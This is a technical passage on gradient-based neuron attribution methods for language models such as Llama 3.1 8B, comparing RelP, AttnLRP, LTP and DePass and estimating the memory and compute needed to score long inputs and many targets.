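Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit RelP's rules for normalisation and attention to a 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues, and the other two rules mainly to MambaLRP, a version of LRP for a different type of language model. Arora and colleagues also cite AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, as a source for the half rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP's efficient form as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass, so it needs a similar amount of compute to RelP. The main difference is that AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a first-order Taylor approximation instead of freezing the attention weights, so credit can also reach the queries and keys that determined where the model attended.

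Jantsch and colleagues use this softmax rule in Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), and let the user choose how much credit each route receives. LTP starts from the unembedding vector of the target token and carries it backward through the layers, which makes it another way of computing $s$. When it passes an MLP block, it becomes

$$s \;\leftarrow\; s + \sum_i \Big[\mu_{\text{up}}\,\text{SiLU}(z_i)\,\tilde u_i + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,\frac{\text{SiLU}(z_i)}{z_i}\,(u_i \cdot x)\,\tilde g_i\Big](d_i \cdot s).$$

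Here $z_i = g_i \cdot x$ is the gate value, a tilde marks weights that include the frozen normalisation, and the two weights $\mu$ sum to 1. The ratio $\text{SiLU}(z)/z$ is the sigmoid factor that RelP freezes. When both $\mu$ weights are 0.5, the formula is identical to RelP's treatment of the MLP.

Attention has three routes, with weights $\mu_V$, $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_K$ that also add up to 1. For one attention head, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $v_j$ the value vector at $j$, and $\bar v_i$ the average of the value vectors under those weights. Let $\lambda_i$ be $s$ at position $i$, translated back through the head's output matrix. The value route passes on $A_{ij}\lambda_i$, as in RelP. The query and key routes depend on

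$$\delta_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)\cdot\lambda_i,$$

the rate at which the target rises when the matching score between $i$ and $j$ rises. It's positive when position $j$ supports the target more than the head's average does. Leaving out the rotation that encodes token positions, the three routes add the following to $s$:

$$\text{value, at } j:\ \tilde W_V \sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij}\lambda_i, \qquad \text{query, at } i:\ \tilde W_Q \sum_{j \le i} \delta_{ij}\frac{k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{key, at } j:\ \tilde W_K \sum_{i \ge j} \delta_{ij}\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

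where $q$ and $k$ are the queries and keys, and $d_h$ is their length.

To conserve the total, each route alone would have to account for the head's whole contribution, as the gate and up routes do for a neuron. The value route does this, but the query and key routes don't, because a softmax whose inputs are all zero still spreads attention evenly over all positions. Its Taylor approximation therefore includes a constant term, and the credit assigned to that term never reaches any token or neuron.

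In the earlier "Colosseum" example, the matching score is 6, the only other position scores 0, and the head contributes 0.998 × 2, or about 2.00, to the logit of "Rome". The value route carries all of this, but the query and key routes carry only 2 × 0.0025 × 6 = 0.03 each. LTP's default weights are 0.5 for values and 0.25 each for queries and keys, so the weighted total is about 1.01 and about half of the credit is lost.

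The loss across a whole layer is smaller because most of the credit bypasses any single head. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer. Over 32 layers that adds up to about 74%, which is consistent with the scores at the input missing the target by 0.73 of its size on average. Plain input times gradient missed by 1.01, about what we would expect if its scores add up to nearly zero, as in the RMSNorm example.

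### How much the chosen weights matter

Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt introduces Eleanor and Deanna, says that Eleanor wanted to give a watermelon to someone, and stops before the name. They ranked the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by score and ran two tests. The first sets the top-ranked components to zero, which should lower the probability of the right answer. The second keeps only those components, which should preserve it. Their overall figure is the area under the second test's curve minus the area under the first's, relative to the full model's probability. It can exceed 100 because a small set of components sometimes gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model.

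| Which weights vary | All on gate, queries and keys | Even split (default) | All on up projection and values | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 144.35 | 87.74 | 45.04 | 153.37 (90% gate) |
| Attention only | 54.07 | 87.74 | 29.14 | 87.74 (even) |
| Both together | 84.10 | 87.74 | 30.04 | 113.53 (70% gate, queries and keys) |

The 29.14 in the second row comes from splitting credit evenly in the MLP and sending all the credit in attention through the values. Those are RelP's rules, although the paper doesn't test RelP by name. Sending some credit through the queries and keys tripled the result on this task. That makes sense, because the model has to find the right name and copy it, which depends heavily on where it attends.

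The best weights also depend on what the researcher is scoring, so weights tuned on one task may not suit another. For input tokens in film reviews, an even split in the MLP was nearly the best setting (38.26, against 38.88 with 60% on the gate), while for components on IOI the best was 90% on the gate. Small differences mean little, because the paper reports single runs and the default setting scores 38.26 on film reviews in this sweep but 30.17 in the main comparison.

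In that main comparison, LTP scored well but not always highest. For the heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it scored 123.50 on simple factual prompts, against 81.39 for attribution patching. On IOI, it scored 86.87 against 84.39, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher than both, at 92.92. LTP's lead was largest on Qwen2.5-32B, at 187.56 against 51.69 on factual prompts, while attribution patching scored higher on GPT-2 Large. Jantsch and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall on IOI to explaining a single logit, which misses components that help by lowering the logits of competing names.

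Because zero is a questionable baseline, Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching on 200 IOI prompts. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and their top 20 components had 14 in common. But the comparison covered only the 1,024 attention heads, so there is no similar evidence for LTP's scores of MLP neurons. The texts were also short, with film reviews of 200 to 500 characters, or roughly 50 to 130 tokens.

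### Carrying the parts forward

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction. It splits the model's internal state into parts at the start, for example one per input token, and carries each part forward through the layers separately. At every point, the parts add up exactly to the model's real state. At the end, the dot product of each part with the unembedding vector of "Rome" gives that part's share of the logit.

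As in RelP, the normalisation factors and attention weights are constants, so these steps apply to each part separately. The MLP needs a rule for dividing each neuron's output among the parts. DePass measures how much part $m$ contributes to the input of neuron $k$, written $a_{m,k}$, and gives it the share

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{e^{a_{m,k}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m',k}}}.$$

These shares always add up to 1, so they account for all of the neuron's output. But a part that contributes nothing to the neuron has $a = 0$, and $e^0$ is 1, so it still gets a share. If one part contributes 2 and another contributes 0, the second gets 12% of the neuron's output. If one part contributes 2 and 999 others contribute 0, the part that activated the neuron gets 0.7%, and the others share the remaining 99.3%. The formula also assigns a share to tokens that come after the neuron's position, which can't have affected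 it. These results follow from the formula as printed. An implementation could leave out the parts that contribute nothing, and Hong and colleagues also compare other ways of dividing the output.

In practice, DePass can still find important tokens. Hong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct false information before factual prompts, which cut its accuracy from 60.63% to 3.30%. They used DePass to find which tokens activated an internal signal of untruthfulness, and masked 30% of the misleading tokens. Accuracy recovered to 59.16%, compared with 16.03% for an earlier masking method. However, the earlier method did better on multiple-choice questions with both Qwen2 models they tested.

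DePass needs more memory and compute as the number of parts grows because each part needs its own copy of the state at every position. For Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 tokens, the stream at one layer holds about 4.1 million numbers. Splitting it by input token raises this to 4.1 billion. Splitting it by the neurons of one MLP layer takes 14,336 copies, and treating each neuron at each position as a separate node takes 14.3 million copies. These don't fit in memory together, so the program has to repeat the forward pass for each batch of copies.

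Processing the parts takes compute even when they run in parallel, though Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because of this parallelism. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Jantsch and colleagues measured 5,452 seconds for DePass and 129 for LTP. But unlike a backward pass, a single decomposition works for every target, because its parts can be compared with any logit or internal direction.

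### What conservation guarantees

When scores add up to the target, a property called conservation, each one can be read as a share of it. Arora and colleagues use this to set a threshold and keep only neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the target. Conservation also prevents scores from doubling repeatedly through MLP blocks. If the total falls short of the target, a rule has lost credit somewhere, as in LTP.

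Many different sets of scores can add up to the same logit. If a method assigned the whole logit to the first token, its scores would still add up to the logit. Direct logit attribution's scores also add up exactly, but it assigns zero to every neuron at an earlier position.

Suppose that, for the neuron with gate value 2 and up value 6, one earlier neuron supplies the whole gate value and another supplies the whole up value. Removing either one brings the activation to zero, so each has a total effect of 10.57. The half rule gives each of them 5.28. LTP with all its weight on the up projection gives 10.57 to the neuron supplying the up value and nothing to the other. Both splits conserve the total, as would any weights that add up to 1. No conserving method can give the correct 10.57 to both, because the two effects add up to 21.14. The sensitivity results reflect this freedom to choose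 the weights. In the MLP-only row, they range from 45 to 153, even though every setting conserves credit through the MLP equally well.

The half rule can also make an estimate worse. Suppose instead that two earlier neurons each supply half of the original input of 2. Removing one leaves an input of 1, and the activation falls from 10.57 to 2.19, a drop of 8.38. RelP gives each neuron a score of 5.28, which is 37% below that drop. Without the halving, each score would be 10.57, which is 26% too high. That is a smaller error, although the two scores would add up to twice the activation.

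In experiments, conserving the total exactly didn't guarantee a good result. DePass does so, but in the comparison by Jantsch and colleagues on film reviews, it did worse than a random ranking of the tokens, at −15.84 against 1.49. LTP, which loses most of the total on its way to the input, had the best result on those reviews. Exact conservation doesn't make a method bad either, since DePass did much better than random on the reading-comprehension questions, at 59.16 against 1.75.

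## How much memory and compute does a long input need?

A backward pass reuses values from the forward pass. It needs a neuron's activation to score that neuron, and it also needs the gate and up values to carry the gradient through a gated MLP. The usual software keeps all of these in GPU memory until the backward pass reaches them. This works for a sentence, but for a book-length input the stored values take far more memory than the model itself.

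The figures below for Llama 3.1 8B are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured in benchmarks. They assume 16-bit precision (two bytes per number) and count a gigabyte (GB) as a billion bytes.

### What an ordinary pass stores

The weights take 16 GB at any input length. Each token adds one residual vector per layer (32 × 4,096 numbers, or 0.26 MB) and one activation per neuron (458,752 numbers, or 0.92 MB). Software that computes gradients automatically also keeps each neuron's up value, its gate value and the SiLU of the gate value, so the MLP blocks take about four times as much memory as their activations alone.

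| Item | Growth with length | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | none | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Residual stream, one copy per layer | linear | 2.1 GB | 34 GB |
| Neuron activations | linear | 7.5 GB | 120 GB |
| Gate values, their SiLU, and up values | linear | 23 GB | 361 GB |
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | linear | 5.4 GB | 86 GB |
| Attention weights | quadratic | 137 GB | 35,000 GB |
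| Gradient of the residual stream, current layer only | linear | 0.07 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Scores of all nodes | linear | 7.5 GB | 120 GB |

The attention weights grow fastest because each of the 1,024 heads has one weight for every pair of positions. Above about 450 tokens, they take more memory than the neuron activations. Almost half of them are zero, since no token attends to later ones, but an ordinary matrix stores the zeros too. The formula for standard attention's activation memory in *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (2025) has a factor of 5 for each head and pair of positions. If that means 5 bytes, the total at 8,192 tokens is 344 GB instead of 137 GB. The total is presumably larger because training software keeps more than one copy.

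Two other uses of memory are easy to avoid. Training computes a gradient for every weight, which would take another 16 GB, but attribution doesn't change the weights, so you can turn these gradients off. Many programs also compute logits at every position, which takes 34 GB at full length with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Attribution needs the logits only at the position of the target.

Short texts don't need the remedies described below. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that groups high-scoring neurons and describes them automatically, measured how far neurons' influence reaches in documents cut to 128 tokens. The neuron activations for one such document take 0.12 GB.

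### How the compute grows

A forward pass uses most of the model's weights in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 14 billion operations per token. This part of the computation grows linearly with the length of the text. Attention adds about 524,000 operations for each earlier token that a position attends to, and a position in a text of $T$ tokens attends to $T/2$ earlier tokens on average.

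At 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 15% to the compute needed for everything else. The two need equal compute at about 53,000 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens attention needs 2.5 times as much as everything else. Increasing the input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens therefore makes it 16 times as long but multiplies the total compute by 48.

The backward pass grows the same way. Nanda's estimate that it takes as much compute as two forward passes comes from training, where about half of the backward work in the linear layers goes into the weight gradients. Without those gradients, the linear layers take about as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass.

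Jantsch and colleagues describe the cost of LTP, their one-pass method, as O(1) in the number of components. In this notation, O(1) means that the cost doesn't grow with the quantity in question. Their complexity appendix compares three methods for scoring $M$ components:

| Method | Passes for $M$ components |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | $M$ forward passes |
| DePass, with $B$ components per batch | $M/B$ forward passes, rounded up |
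| LTP | one backward pass, after the initial forward pass |

The claim is about the number of passes, and it holds equally for attribution patching and RelP. Each score still takes one multiplication, but running the neuron takes about 12,000 multiplications.

It does not cover input length. The same appendix lists the compute for attention in each pass as $O(S^2)$, where $S$ is the number of tokens. If each neuron at each position counts as a component, $M$ also grows in proportion to length. Going from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens then multiplies the compute for a one-pass method by 48 and the compute for patching every node by 16 × 48 = 768.

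### Recomputing layers instead of storing them

The residual stream entering a layer determines everything computed inside that layer. A program can therefore save only these streams during the forward pass and discard the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again from its saved stream, uses the results, and discards them before moving on. This is called gradient checkpointing.

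For Llama 3.1 8B at 131,072 tokens, the saved streams take 34 GB. The extra compute is about one forward pass. The method is exact, because the second run repeats the same operations on the same numbers. (On a GPU, some operations add numbers in a varying order, so the last digits can differ.)

If 34 GB is still too much, the program can save only every eighth stream, which takes 4.3 GB. When it reaches a group of eight layers, it recomputes and saves the streams inside that group, then works backward through them. This reduces the total to about 12 GB but adds almost one more forward pass of compute.

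*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores input tokens by comparing the original text with a version that has the tokens under study masked. It therefore needs two forward passes, followed by a single backward pass that recomputes the activations of both versions one layer at a time.

### Attention without the weight matrix

At 131,072 tokens, the attention weights of a single layer take 1,100 GB, so recomputation alone doesn't save enough memory, even one layer at a time.

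Fused attention computes the same output without ever storing the matrix. For one head and one position, let $s_j$ be the matching score with position $j$ and $v_j$ the value vector there. The head's output is a ratio of two sums:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A program can build up both sums from small groups of positions, called tiles. To stop the exponentials from becoming too large, it also tracks the highest score so far, $m$. When a new tile arrives, it updates $m$, the lower sum $\ell$ and the upper sum $o$:

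$$m' = \max\big(m, \max_j s_j\big), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j .$$

In the earlier example, "Colosseum" had a matching score of 6 and the only other position had 0. If the other position comes first, the program starts with $m = 0$ and $\ell = 1$. After "Colosseum", $m$ is 6 and $\ell$ is $e^{-6} + 1 = 1.0025$. The weight on "Colosseum" is 1/1.0025 = 0.998, the same as before.

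For the backward pass, the program keeps one number per head and position, $L_i = m + \log \ell$, and recomputes any weight it needs as $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$. For all 1,024 heads at 131,072 tokens, these numbers take about 0.5 GB at 32-bit precision. The program must also calculate the matching scores a second time, which adds about half of the arithmetic in forward attention. Fused attention is exact apart from rounding, but its arithmetic still grows quadratically with input length.

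Some attribution rules fit this scheme more easily than others. RelP freezes the attention weights, so it needs only the value route, $\sum_i A_{ij}\lambda_i$. An ordinary fused routine already computes this, so the program only has to block the gradients to the queries and keys. Plain gradients also need $\bar v_i \cdot \lambda_i$, the dot product of the head's output with its gradient, both of which are already available. The finite-change rule of Liang and colleagues uses a different average over each row of weights, which their program computes in one pass over the tiles and applies in further passes.

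The published algorithm for LTP caches every head's attention weights in the forward pass. For Llama 3.1 8B at 8,192 tokens, these weights take up 137 GB, more than three times the memory of the 40 GB GPUs that Jantsch and colleagues used. LTP's query and key formulas have the same structure as the plain gradient, so an implementation could recompute the weights in tiles instead of caching them.

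Fused attention may not keep memory linear in practice. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* reports that measured memory on a single GPU still grew roughly quadratically with input length across the attention routines it tested. One possible cause is the mask that specifies which positions can attend to which. At 131,072 tokens, the mask takes 17 GB if it is stored as a full matrix with one byte per entry.

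### Scoring each layer as the pass reaches it

Even with recomputation, a single MLP layer at 131,072 tokens needs several arrays of 3.8 GB each, including its gate values, up values and activations. Since the MLP works on each position separately, the program can process 1,024 tokens at a time and reuse the same memory. Six of these arrays then take about 0.2 GB in total. The result is exact, and processing the tokens in chunks adds no arithmetic.

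The scores themselves would take 120 GB, but researchers rarely need all 60 billion of them. The program can score each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it and keep only the best $k$ nodes found so far:

1. Run the forward pass with fused attention, saving the stream that enters each layer.
2. Compute the target and its gradient with respect to the final stream. Call this gradient $s$, and start an empty list.
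3. For each layer, from the last to the first:
   - Rerun the attention block from the saved stream to get the stream that enters the MLP.
   - For each block of tokens, recompute the activations $h_{t,i}$ and calculate the scores $(h_{t,i} - b_{t,i})(d_i \cdot s_t)$.
   - Add these nodes to the list and keep the $k$ with the highest scores.
   - Carry $s$ back through the MLP for those tokens.
   - After the last block of tokens, carry $s$ back through attention.
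4. Return the list.

The products $d_i \cdot s_t$ require no extra computation, because the backward pass already computes them to get through the down projection. For the RelP version, the program applies RelP's rules in the two steps that carry $s$ back.

The list ends up with the same $k$ nodes that a full sort of every score would select. A node drops out only when at least $k$ other nodes on the list have higher scores, so it can't belong in the final top $k$. Both procedures have to break ties in the same way, for example by position in the text.

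This argument holds only if each score is final when the program computes it. That is true for a single backward pass, but not for methods that add up scores from several passes, such as integrated gradients. Suppose nodes A, B and C score 5, 4 and 0 in one pass and 0, 4 and 5 in the next. B has the highest total, 8, but a program that keeps only the top node of each pass would discard B both times. IG-activations can avoid this by finishing all the steps for one layer before starting the next, so the program needs space for only one layer's scores at a time. For IG-inputs, each pass covers all the layers, so the program has to keep a running total for every node.

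The same problem arises when ranking whole neurons by their total over all positions, but solving it takes only 458,752 running totals, one per neuron, which fit in less than 2 MB. A running sum over all nodes takes even less memory and lets the program check conservation without keeping the scores.

Arora and colleagues use a 0.5% threshold instead of a fixed $k$. This lets the program accept or reject each node immediately, because the target is available before the backward pass begins. But the number of accepted nodes isn't known in advance, so a long input could produce a long list.

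With recomputation, fused attention, token blocks and a running list of the top 10,000, the estimated peak memory for 131,072 tokens is about 57 GB. The weights take 16 GB, the saved streams 34 GB, and the working space for one layer about 7 GB. That would fit on a single 80 GB GPU, although real software needs some extra memory. At 8,192 tokens, the peak is about 19 GB. If the GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, scoring every node of the 131,072-token input takes roughly a minute.

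Using a matched text as the baseline takes another 34 GB and about two more forward passes, because the program has to recompute $b_{t,i}$ from a second set of saved streams.

### CPU memory, more GPUs and lower precision

**CPU memory** is cheaper and larger than GPU memory, but moving the 34 GB of saved streams takes about 1.4 seconds each way at 25 GB per second. A forward pass over 131,072 tokens takes about 16 seconds at 400 trillion operations per second, so the transfers can run alongside it with little delay. Offloading the streams introduces no error because it only moves data.

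Storing the MLP's internal values makes less sense. The gate and up values for the same text total 240 GB and take about 10 seconds to read back, while recomputing them from the streams takes about 2.5 seconds.

**Several GPUs** can split the work by neuron or by layer. If eight GPUs split the neurons of every layer, each holds an eighth of the weights and neuron activations. But all the neurons in a layer read the same residual stream, so in the basic version each GPU keeps a full copy of the 34 GB of saved streams. If the GPUs split the layers instead, each keeps only the streams for its own four layers. A single input passes through the layers in order, though, so most of the GPUs are idle at any moment.

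The third option, context parallelism, splits the text across GPUs. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* describes this as the only strategy it discusses that deals effectively with activation memory on very long inputs. With eight GPUs, each holds 16,384 tokens, 4.3 GB of saved streams and a full copy of the weights. The GPUs don't need to communicate for the MLP, but for attention they exchange keys and values, about 0.5 GB per layer for the whole text.

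If the text is split into eight consecutive parts, the GPU with the last part does 15 times as much attention work as the one with the first, because later tokens attend to more of the text. Giving each GPU one early piece and one late piece balances the work. Each GPU can keep its own top $k$, and merging the eight lists gives the overall top $k$ by the same argument as before. All three ways of splitting are exact except for rounding, and they add communication rather than arithmetic.

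**Lower precision** is the only remedy here that changes the scores by more than ordinary rounding. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves their memory, adds little arithmetic, and often speeds up the pass. But rounding to a common 8-bit format can change a number by up to 6%, compared with 0.4% for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Meta released the Llama weights.

Errors of that size matter most where effects nearly cancel. In the earlier cancellation example, a 6% error in the indirect effect of −1.8 could change the total from 0.2 to anywhere between about 0.09 and 0.31. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, so the scores describe the rounded model rather than the original.

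Long inputs also produce very small gradients. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 131,072 tokens, each weight is about 0.0000076, and a route through two such heads scales the gradient by about $6 \times 10^{-11}$. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, rounds a number that small to zero, but bfloat16 doesn't because it covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers.

### Why cutting the text into windows is different

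Another way to save memory is to cut the text into windows and run the model on each one separately. This can change the model's activations and answer as well as the attribution scores, because attention can't connect tokens in different windows. Processing the MLP in blocks of tokens avoids this problem because the MLP handles each token separately.

For example, suppose a long guidebook mentions the Colosseum on its first page and ends with the question "Which city is the Colosseum in?" If the first page and the question are in different windows, every neuron on the first page gets a score of zero for the answer "Rome". When an input is split into 16 separate windows of 8,192 tokens, only about 6% of the position pairs that attention could connect are in the same window. Overlapping windows restore some nearby pairs but not the distant ones.

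*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) measures this trade-off for a method that needs an unusual amount of compute because it scores input tokens using second derivatives. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, overlapping windows cut the runtime for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds. The quality score, which measures how far the model's confidence drops when the top-ranked tokens are removed, fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Adding a low-rank approximation of the second derivatives cut the runtime to 580 seconds and recovered some of the lost quality.

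A 7% drop in the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed across examples. The average would fall by about the same amount if windowing left 14 out of 15 examples unchanged and reduced the score of the fifteenth to zero. Windowing is most likely to lower the score on texts whose answer depends on a distant passage, and those texts are often the reason for using a long input.

Splitting a sequence is harmless when the program passes on everything the next piece needs. Liang and colleagues also apply their method to a model with linear-attention layers, which summarise earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. They process these layers in chunks of 64 tokens without losing any influence, because they carry the memory forward from chunk to chunk and its gradient-like slopes backward.

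### Measured costs

Most published measurements are for attribution to input tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FlashTrace, is over 130 times faster than existing ones in tests that include long-context retrieval. Liang and colleagues compared FlashTrace with DeltaTrace on 16 examples using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and peaked at 18.76 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.16 seconds and peaked at 21.49 GB. The model's weights account for about 16 GB of each peak, so DeltaTrace needed only 2 or 3 GB of working memory.

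The paper also reports how long both methods took as the response grew longer, up to lengths where some runs exhausted the GPU's memory. DeltaTrace's backward pass already computes a slope for every activation on its way to the tokens, so neuron scores would take only one more multiplication per node. Its running time and memory use are therefore a reasonable guide to what neuron scores would need, though the paper doesn't report any neuron scores.

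Jantsch and colleagues report runtime and peak memory for two datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, LTP took 129 seconds on the longer reading-comprehension questions and 4.98 seconds on short factual prompts. The datasets contain different numbers of examples, so the ratio doesn't show how runtime grows with length. Peak memory with Llama was 21.6 GB on the short prompts and 17.5 GB on the longer questions. It was higher on the short prompts for all four models they tested, so something other than input length must have determined the peak.

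The comparison with activation patching doesn't seem to cover all the neurons either. Patching took 14.88 seconds on the factual prompts. The model has 458,752 neurons, so running a separate pass for each in that time would require over 30,000 passes per second, even for a single prompt. The test must have involved far fewer components.

None of these papers measures how the memory or time needed to compute neuron scores grows with input length, and such a measurement may not exist yet. The 57 GB estimate for 131,072 tokens still needs a test on real hardware.

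## How should the work be batched when there are many targets?

One backward pass scores every node, but only for one target. For Llama 3.1 8B on 131,072 tokens, the estimate of a minute per text includes 16 seconds for the forward pass, which the program runs only once. Each further target adds about 45 seconds.

The number of targets grows quickly. An answer of 500 tokens has 500 logits to explain, or 2,500 if the researcher wants the top five candidates at each token. After using the scores to find the neurons behind "Rome", the researcher may also want to know what activated those neurons, which makes each of them a target. A thousand targets at 45 seconds each take over 12 hours.

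### Backward passes and forward-mode passes

The gradients form a Jacobian with one row per target and one column per node. The entry for target $k$ and node $n$ is $J_{kn} = \partial T_k/\partial n$. A backward pass starts from a list of weights $v$, one per target, and computes the vector-Jacobian product $v^\top J$. If one target has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, a single pass computes that target's entire row, even if it has billions of entries.

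Forward-mode differentiation computes columns instead. It starts with a tiny change to one node and computes the resulting derivatives through the later layers, alongside the ordinary activations. One pass gives the node's effect on every later neuron and every logit, so forward mode needs fewer passes when there are fewer sources than targets. Finding how one suspected neuron affects each token of a 500-token answer takes one forward-mode pass, compared with 500 passes for the backward method. Forward mode also needs no saved activations, because it computes the derivatives in the same order as the activations.

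Activation patching has the same advantages as forward mode and is exact, since one patched forward pass gives the change in all later values. Forward mode is therefore mostly useful when its scores must be computed with the same rules as a set of backward scores, such as RelP's.

### Edge weights and stopped gradients

To explain a neuron instead of a logit, the program starts the backward pass from the neuron's activation. For an earlier neuron $s$ and a later neuron $t$, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, the edge weight is

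$$w_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where the derivative follows RelP's rules. Arora and colleagues then rescale it by the later neuron's own attribution score:

$$\text{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{w_{s\to t}}{a_t}\times \text{score}(t).$$

This "attribution flow" estimates how much of the target passes from $s$ through $t$. Dividing by $a_t$ also accounts for its sign, because a neuron with a negative activation can still support the target.

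An ordinary backward pass counts some routes more than once. For example, suppose neurons A, B and C are in layers 3, 10 and 20. A has an activation of 1, which adds 2 to B and 0.5 to C through routes that bypass B. Each unit of B adds 0.3 to C. If nothing else feeds these neurons, B is 2 and C is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A backward pass from C gives A an edge weight of 1.1, its total effect, and gives B an edge weight of 0.6. These add up to 1.7, more than C's 1.1, because both include the route through B.

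To isolate the direct effects, the program treats the outputs of all MLP blocks between the two neurons as constants, which stops the gradient there. The edge from A to C is now 0.5 and the edge from B to C is still 0.6, for a total of 1.1. The indirect route remains in the graph as an edge from A to B and another from B to C. If C's score for "Rome" is 0.33, then 0.15 of it comes from A and 0.18 from B.

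A direct edge can still connect two tokens, because the gradient passes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Under RelP's rules, the direct edges into a neuron from all earlier neurons and token embeddings add up to its activation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines edges in nearly the same way, but between the features of a trained replacement for the MLP blocks.

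Like RelP's neuron scores, these edges leave out a neuron's effect on where the model attends. This probably matters in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. Their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but their graph shows hardly any influence from the word "National". They suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns.

Stopping the gradient also saves compute. The MLP blocks hold about four fifths of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B's layers, and the backward pass can skip nearly all the computation that uses them. In those blocks, it needs only the target neuron's gate and up vectors and one dot product for each source neuron.

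### From 500,000 pairs to 1,000 passes

Arora and colleagues start from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on each example to keep edge calculations manageable. These neurons form 499,500 pairs, but one backward pass from a neuron gives its edges from all the others, so about 1,000 passes cover every pair. Integrated gradients with 10 steps would need about 10,000 passes.

Many of the pairs can't have an edge. Two neurons in the same layer don't affect each other, and a source can't come after its target in the text. If the neurons are scattered evenly over a long document, the second condition alone rules out nearly half of the pairs.

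An edge weight also doesn't depend on which logit the researcher is explaining. If a neuron at "Colosseum" matters for 50 tokens of an answer, the program needs to trace its causes only once. Only the flow along the edges changes from token to token, and computing it takes one multiplication per edge.

When there are as many sources as targets, gradients lose their advantage over patching. Resetting each of the 1,000 neurons in turn takes 1,000 forward passes and gives exact total effects on all the others. To get direct effects, the program can hold the intermediate MLP outputs fixed during those passes. Gradients save the most work in the previous step, when the program has to find the 1,000 neurons among hundreds of millions of nodes.

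### Four ways to share the work

| What the program combines | Shared | Separate copies | Wasted work | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several texts in one batch | weights | saved values for each text | padding up to the longest text | none |
| Several targets on one text | weights and saved values | one gradient per target | layers and tokens that a target doesn't depend on | none |
| Several targets added into one | everything | none | none | separate scores |
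| Several GPUs, each with a full model | nothing | weights, and saved values if they share a text | waiting for the slowest GPU | none |

Several texts can share a backward pass because they don't interact. The program adds up one target from each text, and the gradient of the sum still gives each text its own scores. But the program has to pad shorter texts to the length of the longest. With texts of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the batch has 32,000 positions for 15,000 real tokens, so 53% of the compute in the linear layers goes to padding. In standard attention, where compute grows with the square of the length, 67% goes to padding. Grouping texts of similar length avoids most of this waste.

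Edge calculations also waste work when texts retain different numbers of neurons. If four texts retain 100, 150, 200 and 400 neurons and each pass handles one neuron per text, the batch needs 400 passes, which provide 1,600 slots for 850 targets.

At full length, a second text does not fit in memory. It would add 34 GB of saved streams, raising the estimated peak from 57 GB to over 90 GB. A single long text should also keep the GPU busy, so a larger batch would gain little speed.

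**Several targets on one text** need only one forward pass. If the text includes the model's answer, that pass covers every answer token, since later tokens don't change earlier activations. The simplest method keeps everything from the forward pass in memory until the last target is done. With fused attention, this takes about 54 GB for 8,192 tokens, including the weights. At 131,072 tokens it would take over 600 GB, so the program has to recompute each layer instead.

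The program can still share the recomputation of layers among targets by carrying several gradients down through the layers together. Each gradient of the residual stream takes 1.1 GB at full length, so 16 targets raise peak memory to about 73 GB, provided the program processes them one at a time inside each layer. At 16 targets per sweep, a thousand targets need 63 sweeps through the model. The time spent recomputing layers falls from over four hours to 17 minutes, although computing the gradients still takes as much arithmetic as before. Grouping targets by layer and position also helps, because a neuron in layer 5 at token 100 depends on only a small part of the computation.

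**Summing the targets into one** takes a single pass, however many targets there are. In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues select neurons this way, using the sum of the top five logits. A neuron that adds 0.6 to the "Rome" logit and subtracts 0.6 from the "Paris" logit scores zero, although it raises the difference between them by 1.2. Another that adds 0.3 to all five logits scores 1.5, although it leaves the differences between them unchanged.

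ADAG later calculates each selected neuron's contribution to the five logits separately. This shows opposite effects among the selected neurons, but it can't recover neurons that the sum already eliminated.

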